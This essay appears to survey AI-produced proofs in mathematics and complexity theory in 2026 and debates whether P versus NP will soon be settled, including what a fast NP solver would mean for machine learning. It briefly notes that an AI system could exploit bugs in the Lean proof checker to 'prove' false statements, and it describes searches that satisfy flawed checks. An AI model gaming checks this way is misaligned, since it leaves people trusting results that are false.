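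One older link between algebra and Boolean circuits has become less useful. In 2004 Valentine Kabanets and Russell Impagliazzo proved that if there is a fast test, without randomness, for whether an algebraic circuit computes zero, then there is a lower bound either for NEXP against polynomial-size Boolean circuits or for the permanent against algebraic ones. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* develops their method, in which a program guesses small circuits for polynomials in VNP, checks them, and uses them to solve a hard problem. Because the lower bound for the permanent is now known, such a test would no longer imply anything about NEXP through their theorem.

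Fortnow concluded on 24 November that the proof does not provide a technique for "the full power of computation", and that P versus NP remained far out of reach. Varun Kanade of Oxford University told *New Scientist* that the classical problem still needs new mathematical methods (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). Tom Gur of Cambridge University told the magazine that the proofs go far beyond earlier techniques and offer powerful tools for studying hardness. He added that researchers must still find out how widely the tools apply.

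### A first result for Boolean circuits

Daniel Weis partly answered Gur's question almost at once. Zhou reports that on 25 November Weis proved the first superlinear lower bound on the size of Boolean circuits for a problem in NP, using a theorem from OpenAI's matrix multiplication paper from the day before. The problem is also in P, and for inputs of N bits it needs at least about N(log N)^η gates, for some fixed η above 0.

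OpenAI's theorem applies to Boolean functions because it represents the truth table as a tensor and each AND, OR or NOT gate as a small tensor. A Boolean circuit then becomes a tensor network of about the same size. The network only has to be correct when its inputs are zeros and ones, so it does not have to compute a particular polynomial. Weis's proof must also use something that does not algebrise, since algebrising methods cannot prove a bound of this kind.

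Zhou extended the bound to satisfiability, but the proof uses easy formulas. Each clause has a single term, so a formula is unsatisfiable only if it contains both a variable and its negation. A circuit with about N log N gates can check for this by sorting the terms by name and comparing neighbours. Repeating each term three times turns these formulas into 3-SAT instances without making them harder. The bound for these formulas therefore can't rise much above N log N, which is only 64 times N even for inputs of 2^64 bits. To prove P ≠ NP, researchers would have to apply the method to harder formulas and push the bound past N², N³ and every other fixed power of N.

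## Does AI's record in mathematics make a resolution likely soon?

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, recalls suggesting then that such results might stay rare, and admits that this "did not age well". Six of the seven Millennium Prize problems were open at the start of September. By the end of November, AI systems had solved two of them and settled several of the main questions in complexity theory.

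| Date in 2026 | Result | Source of the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| May | The Erdős unit distance conjecture is false | OpenAI |
| August | Ten open problems solved | OpenAI |
| 8 September | The Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow do not always have smooth solutions | OpenAI |
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, including Unique Games and L = BPL | OpenAI |
| 26 October | The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI, then Anthropic |
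| Early November | The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits quantum speedups, is true | Anthropic |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Anthropic |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 24 November | The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 | OpenAI |

The two Millennium problems were solved in steps. OpenAI's counterexample for Navier–Stokes built on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in 2023 for related equations. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were following the same programme, and that Buckmaster posted their progress hours before OpenAI's announcement.

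The Riemann hypothesis, which is that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part ½, was proved in stages. In August, Claude, working with researchers, proved this for at least two-thirds of the zeros. In October, OpenAI's model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8, and Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis 45 days later.

### Three results in complexity theory

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns equations such as x − y = 3, in which numbers wrap round at some prime p, as hours do on a clock. If some setting of the variables satisfies every equation, it is easy to find by guessing the value of one variable and using the equations to work out the others. If 1% of the equations are faulty, this method fails because errors spread through the whole system. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, reproduces a precise version by Dana Moshkovitz,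 a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. The conjecture is that, for a large enough p, it is NP-hard to find a setting that satisfies even 1% of the equations when some setting satisfies 99%.

Attempts at a proof used error-correcting codes, which encode an answer with so much redundancy that a few spot checks expose an inconsistent one. Two older codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard code, had limitations that nobody could overcome. OpenAI's model invented a code with a recursive, tree-like construction, which Moshkovitz described to Aaronson as "some alien craziness". The paper also gives direct proofs of NP-hardness for the conjecture's main applications.

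L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Such a program can keep track of a fixed number of positions in the input but can't store a copy of it. BPL is the corresponding class for programs that may make random choices and occasionally give wrong answers. L = BPL means that the random choices don't let these programs solve more problems. Few experts had doubted this, though a group of researchers had been trying to prove it. Both classes lie inside P, so the theorem has no direct bearing on NP.

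The matrix multiplication result had two parts, an algorithm and a lower bound. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in the late 1960s, and later researchers lowered it to about 2.373. In October, OpenAI released an algorithm with exponent 9/4, or 2.25, based on a completely different approach. The exponent cannot be below 2, because any method has to read all the entries, but nobody had proved that it was above 2. OpenAI's November paper proved that no algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. On the same evening, the company released matching upper and lower bounds on the number of steps needed to compute the Fourier transform, another basic computation for which the exact number had been an open question since the 1960s.

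### The number of attempts and their cost

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the October release took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the company put the number of attempted problems at about 4,000. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

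Counting all 372 problems as solved, out of 4,000 attempted, gives a success rate of about 9%. But *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 63% of the 372 as fully solved, with special cases solved in another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or just under 6% of the problems attempted. Ninety of the solved problems appear on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems, so they were not all obscure. Only 21% were counterexamples.

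OpenAI's success rate depends heavily on which problems it chooses. Leech and colleagues note that the company reported a 45% rate in an earlier announcement. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten August results, which would be a rate of 2%.

The cost varies even more. Leech and colleagues put the average October result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI used 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and Gasarch cites press estimates of around $15 million. That would pay for 15,000 to 150,000 average October results. The October success rate therefore mostly measures what a small effort achieves. The proof about zeros above 7/8 did not come from the standard procedure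 either, and probably took far more than three hours.

### How Lean makes a large search possible

An expert may need weeks to find the mistake in a long proof, and most attempts at hard problems fail. Thousands of AI-generated proofs would be more of a burden than a help if a human had to read them all. Lean checks proofs automatically, so a company can run thousands of attempts and discard the failures unread.

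People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they wanted, but this can be quick even when the proof is enormous. The October theorem about zeros has a nine-line statement that uses the standard definition of the zeta function from Lean's library. The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17.4 million lines, too many for anyone to read.

Earlier formalisations needed teams of volunteers to fill in details. In his 2022 article, Fortnow called it a distant dream to have an AI system do this for one of his own papers. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he writes that he had failed to imagine that AI models would be finding the proofs themselves within five years.

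By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of its October proofs and repaired 14 others. But Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, observes that by 20 November no AI result with a Lean proof had needed a retraction, whereas several without one had. He also wants developers to fix Lean's remaining bugs urgently, because an AI system could exploit one to "prove" a false statement, though he saw no sign that this had happened. The danger grows with the scale of the search, because a search that keeps every proof Lean accepts would also keep one that exploited a bug.

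Proofs in complexity theory pose their own difficulty for Lean because they constantly rely on remarks that some simple procedure obviously runs in polynomial time. In Lean, someone has to derive each of these from the definition of a Turing machine, a very simple model of a computer, which is laborious even for a procedure that combines two strings bit by bit. The blog post *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) used this to explain why the proof of L = BPL had no Lean version, but OpenAI had released one before the post went up. The difficulty is therefore unlikely to delay a proof of P ≠ NP for long.

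### Aaronson's case that a proof is near

On 24 November, the day after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, Aaronson had no idea whether a proof of P ≠ NP would come in a day, a month or a year. That evening he saw OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication. On 25 November he wrote that he felt, for the first time, that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far", but he gave no date.

His main reason was that AI had now proved lower bounds, which complexity theorists had found much harder to get than algorithms. He had never expected proving that the matrix exponent is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. If the two problems were almost equally hard, P ≠ NP should now be within reach. But he may have been wrong, and the matrix bound may have been a much easier problem.

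The size of the matrix bound suggests that it was easier to prove than P ≠ NP would be. Two n-by-n tables contain 2n² numbers, so if N is the length of the input, the new bound is about N^1.125 steps, counting only arithmetic operations. Proving P ≠ NP requires a bound that exceeds every fixed power of N and applies to programs that manipulate bits.

The Riemann hypothesis offers some support for Aaronson's way of reasoning. The number theorist Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined proving the October result about zeros without also proving the full hypothesis. AI proved only the October result at first, but a proof of the full hypothesis soon followed. Experts had judged the two to be similarly difficult, and their judgment turned out to be a useful guide to what would be proved next.

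Lower bounds can also improve quickly. The lower bound on the size of a determinant that equals an n-by-n permanent was about n² until OpenAI's release of 6 October raised it to n³. Seven weeks later, the proofs of VP ≠ VNP raised it above every polynomial.

The search also involves released models. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published the first algorithm that finds, in linear time and without randomness, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The problem had been open for decades, and they credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A reader of Aaronson's blog pointed to a website where people were contributing money and AI agents to a joint search for a proof of P ≠ NP.

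### Fortnow's case that it is not

Fortnow does not dispute any of these results. In *Open No More* (2026), written the morning after the October release, he judged that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades, but that none of it brought P versus NP any closer. On the blog *Computational Complexity*, he called VP ≠ VNP the most important complexity result of the year so far, but it did not change his mind about P versus NP either.

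In early November he wrote that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, but he still believed that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI will not find on its own. In a December post on Computational Complexity, he wrote that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", because nobody has a good approach and nobody really understands computation. He added that even the people who build neural networks do not understand why they are so powerful. He compared using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon.

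A thousand cavemen could not build a rocket, because it depends on a long sequence of earlier inventions. The comparison applies to AI systems if they only make many separate attempts, but the October release already contains proofs that build on one another. OpenAI's model used two new theorems from the release to prove that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Four other papers in the release cite the result about zeros of the zeta function. Daniel Weis's lower bound for Boolean circuits also used a theorem that OpenAI had published the day before. These sequences are short compared with the one Fortnow has in mind, but AI is producing new results for them quickly.

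A reader named Patrick made a related objection under the December post. He argued that if AI can soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematical research in months or even days, being sure that it will fail is like being sure that humans would have failed for hundreds of years. His example was the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. Ruling out every possible arrangement must once have looked hopeless, but mathematicians eventually did it with techniques that did not exist when Kepler proposed the conjecture.

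Fortnow could reply that the Kepler conjecture became provable once Thomas Hales had reduced it to a large but finite calculation, and that no such reduction is known for P versus NP. Patrick's argument also assumes that AI would reproduce all the work of those centuries, including the rare new ideas. If AI only combined existing ideas faster, it might run out of useful combinations before settling the question.

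So the disagreement is partly about whether AI systems can find new techniques. One of the October results was that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always differ. The previous bound came from a cleverly chosen network of 1,581 points. OpenAI's model instead proved that any such five-colouring could be turned into a more regular kind, and then that the regular kind is impossible. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had assumed that the model found a larger network. Others had studied regular colourings, but this way of using them was new. The code in the Unique Games proof seems to be a larger departure from earlier work.

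These examples count against the idea that AI only searches more thoroughly than people do. They do not show that AI can supply whatever P versus NP needs. Gasarch doubts that current language models can come up with truly new ideas, though he thinks they may help design systems that can. He also suspects that 99% of theorems use mathematics that is already known, so new techniques may be needed less often than it sounds.

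Fortnow's claim that AI will not find the techniques on its own is plausible but untested. His prediction that nobody will find a proof in his lifetime is much harder to defend, because it requires that people and AI systems, working together, fail for decades while the AI systems keep improving. Fortnow has also said that he can't predict what AI systems will prove next, which is hard to reconcile with near-certainty that they won't resolve P versus NP.

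### Why the success rate does not transfer

The 9% is an average over all 4,000 problems, so it shouldn't be treated as the chance that a similar effort would settle P versus NP. If 1,000 of the problems were within the model's reach and it solved 37% of those but none of the other 3,000, the overall rate would be about 9%, although no single problem had a 9% chance. The solved problems are bound to be easier for the model, on average, than the unsolved ones. What is known about P versus NP, including the barriers to proving it, suggests that it is harder than nearly all of the 4,000.

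Other comparisons give very different answers. Two of the six open Millennium problems were settled between September and November. If each remaining problem had a one-in-three chance of being settled every three months, P versus NP would have about an 80% chance of being settled within a year. But AI has had no success in proving that some problem in NP needs general Boolean circuits of more than N² gates, which is another possible comparison. The record does not show which comparison is right, so it cannot be used to derive a probability.

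An AI's failure to solve a problem can also be weaker evidence of the problem's difficulty than it seems. Aaronson was surprised that the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was missing from the October release. He assumed that OpenAI had tried it, and wondered whether it was much harder than the problems its model had solved. A few weeks later, the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof it had found with an internal Claude model. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying in August that the company had tried other major problems without success, but had not spent much on each. AI solved its first Millennium problem the next month, after a far more expensive effort.

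Future success depends on whether companies keep trying to solve open problems with AI. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on its October release had asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and OpenAI declined. Gasarch also wonders how long the work will continue, because mathematicians with open problems are not a large market.

A proof of P ≠ NP within a few years is now a serious possibility, which would have been hard to argue a year ago. The main reason is the sudden progress on lower bounds, and the number of solved problems adds little to the case.

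### Past forecasts

Gasarch has compared his forecasts for the Unique Games Conjecture with what happened. The table also lists predictions that he, Fortnow and an acquaintance of Aaronson's made about AI and mathematics.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasarch | 2006 | A proof of Unique Games by 2011 | 15 years too early |
| Gasarch | 2016 | A proof of Unique Games by 2026 | Correct |
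| Gasarch | January 2026 | A proof of Unique Games in 10 to 20 years | OpenAI released one in October |
| Fortnow | 2022 | AI that fills in and checks the details of his proofs is a long way off | It arrived within five years |
| Fortnow and Gasarch | 1 September 2026 | AI might not solve a Millennium problem for a while | OpenAI announced a solution seven days later |
| A guest at a dinner with Aaronson | 19 November 2026 | Perhaps several more years until AI proves the Riemann hypothesis | The news came the next morning |

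Gasarch made his first forecast before AI could do research mathematics, and he expected progress too soon. In every forecast since 2022, the predicted date was too late. Someone who corrected for this recent error would expect P versus NP to be resolved sooner, perhaps much sooner.

However, people mostly write about forecasts that turned out wrong. A prediction on 5 October that a given problem on OpenAI's list would not appear in the release would have been right more than nine times out of ten. The failed forecasts in the table are memorable because the problems were famous, and they are a reason to distrust confident predictions about timing in either direction, including "not in my lifetime".

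In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove the main hardness assumptions in the near future. One of his examples, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, stood for another ten years until OpenAI's model refuted it. Fortnow was right about what people would do with the methods they had, and his view of P versus NP may prove right in the same limited sense.

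### Results that would count as evidence

If AI systems solved another thousand open problems in number theory and geometry, that would show that they had become better mathematicians, but not that they were getting closer to P versus NP. Progress on three more specific problems would be stronger evidence:

- A lower bound of N^1.1 gates, or any other fixed power above 1, for general Boolean circuits that solve some problem in NP. Weis's bound of November exceeds N only by a power of log N.
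- The Boolean version of VP ≠ VNP, which would show that the new methods can deal with circuits that manipulate bits.
- A proof that some problem in NEXP, the exponential-time version of NP, has no polynomial-size circuits. The circuits would then be as general as P ≠ NP requires, and only the class of problems would still be too large.

In the other direction, an algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.9) steps would be a reason to take P = NP more seriously.

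These results might come only shortly before a proof of P ≠ NP. The determinant bound went from n³ to more than every polynomial in 48 days, and the Riemann hypothesis was settled about three months after the proof for two-thirds of the zeros. A proof of P ≠ NP could also come before any of the three. Their absence as of early December is therefore better evidence about the next few weeks than about the next few years.

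## What could AI systems do with a fast algorithm for NP problems?

Suppose a program could decide correctly, and fast enough for everyday use, whether any given formula is satisfiable. It would handle every problem in NP, and several of the main tasks in AI are NP problems or close relatives of them. In the Axios article *AI's assault on the impossible*, Basu and Sabin (2026) list "designing and training future AI systems" among the things a practical method could transform.

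### Learning as an NP search

Machine learning looks for a rule that fits examples. The examples might be m X-ray images, each with a doctor's verdict of healthy or ill. The question of whether a circuit with at most s gates can give the doctor's verdict on all m images is in NP, because a computer can check a proposed circuit by running it on every image, which takes about m × s steps.

The ideal solver's yes-or-no answers are enough to find the smallest such circuit. If that circuit has fewer than a million gates, a binary search over s finds its size in about 20 questions. The learner can then find the circuit itself one bit at a time, just as it could use a yes-or-no program for SAT to find a satisfying setting.

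Researchers call this method Occam learning because it is a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) proposed using it to train a computer on the inputs and outputs of a human expert. A computer could learn English grammar from correct and incorrect sentences alone, if people parse sentences with a reasonably simple algorithm. Fortnow wrote in *The Status of the P Versus NP Problem* that the method would make vision, translation and all other learning tasks trivial.

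Finding the smallest rule is also as hard as anything in NP. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved this for short programs using randomised reductions, so a fast general method for finding them would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP. Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues (2026), in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, studied circuits with only AND and OR gates. They assumed a randomised form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the algorithms of October 2026 refuted. But their construction still implies that a polynomial-time method for even roughly estimating the size of the smallest fitting circuit would solve 3-SAT in about 2^(c√n) steps for some constant c, far fewer than any known algorithm needs.

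### How much data the smallest circuit needs

A circuit that fits the old examples is useful only if it also gets new ones right. A counting argument gives a number of examples that is enough to ensure this. The argument holds if the same random process produces the old and new examples, and if some circuit in the set H being searched is always right.

Call a circuit bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new examples. A bad circuit gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If H contains |H| circuits, the chance that any bad one fits all m examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

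m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

This is the Occam bound, a basic result of the theory of learning that Leslie Valiant founded in 1984. In a circuit with a million gates, 4 bits identify which of the 16 possible two-input operations a gate performs, and about 20 bits identify the source of each of its two inputs. Each gate therefore takes about 44 bits to describe, and the whole circuit takes about 44 million. So there are at most about 2^44,000,000 such circuits, and ln|H| is about 30 million. For an error rate of 1%, the bound is about 3 billion examples. Reducing the chance of failure, δ, to one in a billion adds only about 2,000 examples.

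A learner may manage with fewer examples on a particular problem, but sometimes computation can't replace data. There are 1,048,576 possible inputs of 20 bits, and every pattern of yes and no answers to them can be produced by some circuit with fewer than a million gates. If the true pattern is arbitrary, knowing the answers for half the inputs doesn't help a learner predict the other half, even with unlimited computing power. So P = NP would remove the difficulty of searching for a rule, but the learner would still need examples that distinguish that rule from others.

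A fast algorithm would let AI systems learn some rules without the extra data that slow search makes necessary. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) constructed a set of such rules in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*. Each rule belongs to one formula with n variables. Given that formula and a number i, the rule outputs the ith bit of an encoded copy of a setting of the variables that satisfies the formula. For every other input, it outputs 0.

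One example that contains the formula is enough in principle, because the learner can solve the formula and work out the other answers. A learner that can't solve it has to collect the solution piece by piece from about n examples. Blanc and colleagues proved that if no fast randomised algorithm solves the NP-complete problems, some sets of rules can't be learned quickly from close to the minimum number of examples. If such an algorithm exists, almost all the sets of rules that researchers commonly study can be learned that way. The formula case is artificial, though, and nobody knows how much of the data used to train today's AI systems makes up for weak search.

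### Noisy data and short programs

Doctors make mistakes, so there may be no small circuit that matches every verdict, and a large circuit that does would reproduce the mistakes. The learner can instead test whether some circuit with at most s gates agrees with at least k of the m verdicts. This problem is still in NP, because the checker only has to count the agreements. The learner can then balance size against accuracy, for example by minimising the combined length of the circuit's description and a list of the verdicts it doesn't match.

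Noise greatly increases the amount of data needed. Suppose every million-gate circuit's error rate on the examples must be within one percentage point of its true error rate. The standard bound then replaces 1/ε with 1/(2ε²), which raises the 3 billion examples to about 150 billion.

Learning from noisy data is closely tied to how hard NP problems are on typical inputs. Hirahara and Nanashima prove in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* that NP is hard on average if and only if it is hard on average to estimate, within a certain factor, the length of the shortest program that predicts such data well.

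Programs can express many rules more briefly than circuits, because a program can repeat a step with a loop while a circuit needs new gates for each repetition. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers by the school method takes a circuit of about 6,000 gates. The Occam bound for learning a circuit of that size with 1% error is about 12 million examples. A program for the same task might take 200 characters, or 1,600 bits, which lowers the bound to about 110,000 examples.

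The ideal solver could also search for programs if the question included a time limit, such as "is there a program of at most s bits that gives the right answer to every example within t steps?" Without the limit, a checker might run a program that never stops. No algorithm can find the shortest program in general when programs may run for any length of time, even if P = NP. Aaronson suggests an NP search for a 10-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia in a reasonable time. He thinks the program might have to encode many of the principles of human intelligence.

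### The comparison with gradient descent

Current AI systems learn by gradient descent. A designer chooses how the parts of a neural network connect, and a training program starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient descent does not look for the smallest network, and for large networks no known theorem guarantees that it finds the best weights. In *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible*, Fortnow hopes that the smallest models would do better on unfamiliar inputs, but concedes that nobody can test this.

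The Occam bound does not show how large the improvement would be. According to Fortnow's article, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights and 410 billion tokens (pieces of words) of training text. If each weight takes 16 bits, the bound requires about 190 trillion examples to guarantee 1% error, more than 400 times what GPT-3 had. The bound therefore guaranteed nothing about GPT-3, yet GPT-3 could write essays on request. Gradient descent seems to favour networks that generalise well, which the bound does not take into account because it counts all possible networks. The smallest circuit might be much better than a network trained by gradient descent, or gradient descent might already provide most of the benefit.

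Training large models would also require the ideal solver to be extremely fast. A formula that describes a circuit's behaviour on all the examples needs at least one variable for every gate on every example. The table shows how long a solver would need to find circuits of various sizes if it took n² steps on n variables and ran at 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers.

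| Gates | Examples for 1% error | Variables in the formula | Time at n² steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7 million | 1.7 billion | 3 seconds |
| 10,000 | 21 million | 2.1 × 10^11 | 12 hours |
| 100,000 | 260 million | 2.6 × 10^13 | 21 years |
| 1 million | 3 billion | 3 × 10^15 | 290,000 years |

An n² solver that could factor 200-digit numbers in minutes would still be far too slow to find a million-gate circuit from 3 billion examples. Gradient descent needs much less computation at this scale, because one pass through the data takes only about three times as much computation as running the finished network on it. To replace gradient descent for large models, a solver would need a running time close to proportional to the length of the formula. A slower solver could still discover small, exact rules.

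### Gödel's letter and the search for proofs

On 20 March 1956, Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about a machine that determines whether a logical formula has a proof of n symbols (Gödel, 1956, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*). He asked how quickly the number of steps must grow with n for the best possible machine, and could show only that it grows at least in proportion to n.

Gödel wrote that if a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of length n in about kn or kn² steps, for some constant k, machines could entirely replace the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from formulating the axioms. A mathematician would choose a very large n, and if the machine found no proof, there would be "no point in thinking further about the problem".

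Gödel thought such slow growth was entirely possible. If there are N possible proofs to try, kn² steps means roughly (log N)² steps instead of N. For example, an alphabet of 64 symbols gives 2^6000 strings of 1,000 symbols. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 6,000, whose square is only 36 million. Gödel knew of comparable savings in number theory and wondered whether testing for primes might allow one. Researchers showed that it does in 2002, when they found a polynomial-time test.

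An ideal solver could find short formal proofs one symbol at a time, because a program such as Lean can check them quickly. Only the proof's length and the time needed to check it would matter, not how difficult the idea behind it is.

In 2017 Aaronson said that nobody would search by brute force for a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis of up to a billion lines, but that people could seriously consider such a search if P = NP with a practical algorithm. Alpöge and Claude have since found a formal proof without such an algorithm. It has 17.4 million lines, or about 870 million characters at 50 characters a line. A machine that performed 10^18 steps a second could find a proof of that length in under a second if the search took n² steps, where n is the number of characters, but would need about 21 years if it took n³.

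An ideal solver would also give definite negative answers. When today's AI systems fail to prove a theorem, they may have missed a proof that exists. If the solver found no proof of up to a trillion symbols, no proof within that length would exist. Mathematicians could then consider adding an axiom, but the solver could not determine which axioms they ought to accept.

Formal proofs can be much longer than the ones mathematicians write. *The Status of the P Versus NP Problem* proposes training a program to recognise valid proofs written in the style of journal articles, then searching for proofs under 100 pages long that the program accepts. Impagliazzo suggested something similar in 1995, adding that a computer might even learn to find papers acceptable to FOCS, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

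This plan could fail because the Occam bound limits the recogniser's mistakes only on texts like those in its training data, while the solver would search every possible text. One hundred pages hold about 300,000 characters, so there are more than 10^500,000 possible texts of that length. Even if the recogniser wrongly accepted only one in 10^100,000 of these texts, it would accept more than 10^400,000 false proofs, and the solver might return any of them.

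### Programs that are correct on every input

Impagliazzo also expected P = NP to change programming. A programmer would specify how the output should relate to the input, without explaining how to compute it. Whenever the program ran, the solver would search for an output that met the specification.

It would often be better to search once for a fast program that always works. The question is then "is there a program of at most s bits that gives a correct output for every input of n bits?" This does not look like an NP problem, because the evidence would be a program and checking it directly would mean testing 2ⁿ inputs. But the solver can handle it in two steps:

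1. Given a program, ask whether there is an input on which it fails. A single failure is short evidence, so this question is in NP and the solver can answer it quickly. If the answer is no, the program is always correct.
2. Use that test as the check in a second search. "Is there a program of at most s bits that passes the test?" is now an NP question too, so the solver can find the program bit by bit.

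Computer scientists classify such questions by how many times they alternate between "there is" and "for every". NP questions have the form "there is a piece of evidence that passes a fast check". The question about programs adds a "for every", which places it on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The hierarchy contains every problem that can be stated with a fixed number of alternations and a fast check. If P = NP, the solver can eliminate the "there is" and "for every" phrases one at a time, starting with the innermost, so every problem in the hierarchy is in P.

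Each elimination makes the next one slower. If the solver takes n² steps, the test for failures takes about n² steps, and translating that test into a formula gives about n² variables. The second search therefore takes about n⁴ steps, and a third would take about n⁸. For n = 1,000, the second search takes about 10^12 steps and the third would take about 10^24.

Engineers could use the failure test on its own to verify neural networks. *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* mentions that changing a few pixels can make a system read a stop sign as a speed limit. It is an NP question whether changing at most ten pixels would have this effect on a particular photograph. The solver would either find such a change or show that none exists. It could then run a second search for network weights that allow no such change to any photograph in a collection.

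Finding the smallest circuit that behaves exactly like a given one is another problem on the second level, and solving it could compress a trained network without changing its behaviour. *Oracles Are Subtle But Not Malicious* notes that a fast algorithm for NP, together with random choices, is enough to find a circuit within a factor of roughly n/log n of the smallest. The smallest circuit might still be impossible for people to understand. Fortnow replies that people usually want to understand a circuit to establish its properties, and that if P = NP they could establish those directly.

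These applications need an algorithm that works in the worst case. Impagliazzo describes a hypothetical world, Heuristica, in which NP problems are easy on typical inputs but not on all of them. There, the test for failures would work on most circuits. But a designer wants the smallest circuits, which are rare and might be among the exceptions.

Planning is an NP problem when the planner has an accurate simulator and the plan is short. The problem is to decide whether some sequence of at most T actions reaches the goal, and the planner can check any proposed sequence by running the simulator. If the simulator includes chance events, the planner also needs to estimate how likely a plan is to fail. When that probability is one in a trillion, seeing a single failure would take about a trillion random trials. Aaronson cites a theorem by Larry Stockmeyer implying that if P = NP, a polynomial-time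 algorithm could estimate even such a small probability to within 1% of its true value. Computing the probability exactly might still be hard.

### Games and very long plans

A chess player wants a move such that for every reply there is a further move, and so on until the end of the game. The number of alternations grows with the length of the game, so the problem does not fit in any fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy. Even if each alternation only doubled the work, 40 moves by each side would multiply it by 2^80, or about 10^24.

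Finding the winner in games like chess and Go on boards of arbitrary size is typically as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains NP, but P = NP is not known to imply P = PSPACE, so a fast algorithm for NP problems might not solve these games quickly. Aaronson notes that perfect play in generalised chess provably takes exponential time if the number of moves is unlimited, so it would be hard even if P = PSPACE.

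However, this limit applies only to perfect play. Fortnow suggests using P = NP to look for an efficient chess program that beats every efficient program slightly smaller than itself, if there is one. That question has only two alternations. In any case, machine learning has already produced programs that easily beat all human players. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind developed in 2017, learned chess and Go from the rules alone.

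Some plans are too long to check even without an opponent. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving a stack of 64 discs takes 2^64 − 1 moves, so a list of the moves is too long to serve as quickly checkable evidence that a solution exists. Deciding whether any plan reaches a goal, with no limit on the plan's length, is generally PSPACE-complete.

### Missing facts and faulty checks

An ideal solver could not supply facts missing from the data. Two small circuits might both fit every result of a drug trial but predict different outcomes for the next patient. Deciding whether their predictions differ for any possible patient is an NP problem, so the solver could help researchers choose an informative experiment, but they would still have to run it. Fortnow also points out a statistical risk in generating hypotheses automatically. At the usual 95% confidence level, about one in 20 false hypotheses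 passes a test by chance, so if a machine proposed 10,000 false ones, about 500 would be accepted.

People also have goals for which they cannot write a fast check, such as composing a symphony as good as Mozart's. Aaronson suggests using a practical algorithm for NP to train a neural network on the preferences of hundreds of experts so that it could recognise great music, but only experience would show how well it worked. Like the recogniser of proofs, the network might be accurate on music that people have written and still give its highest scores to noise that the solver found.

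An exact search makes such errors more dangerous, because it returns whatever passes the check. Suppose a programmer wants to sort lists and asks for the shortest program whose output is always in ascending order. The solver could return a program that always outputs an empty list. In this case, the programmer can fix the error by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input.

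The solver would exploit bugs in a proof checker in the same way, but it could also help expose them. Mathematicians could first have it search for a proof that 0 = 1, up to a chosen length. If it found none, they would know that the checker accepts no such proof of that length or shorter.

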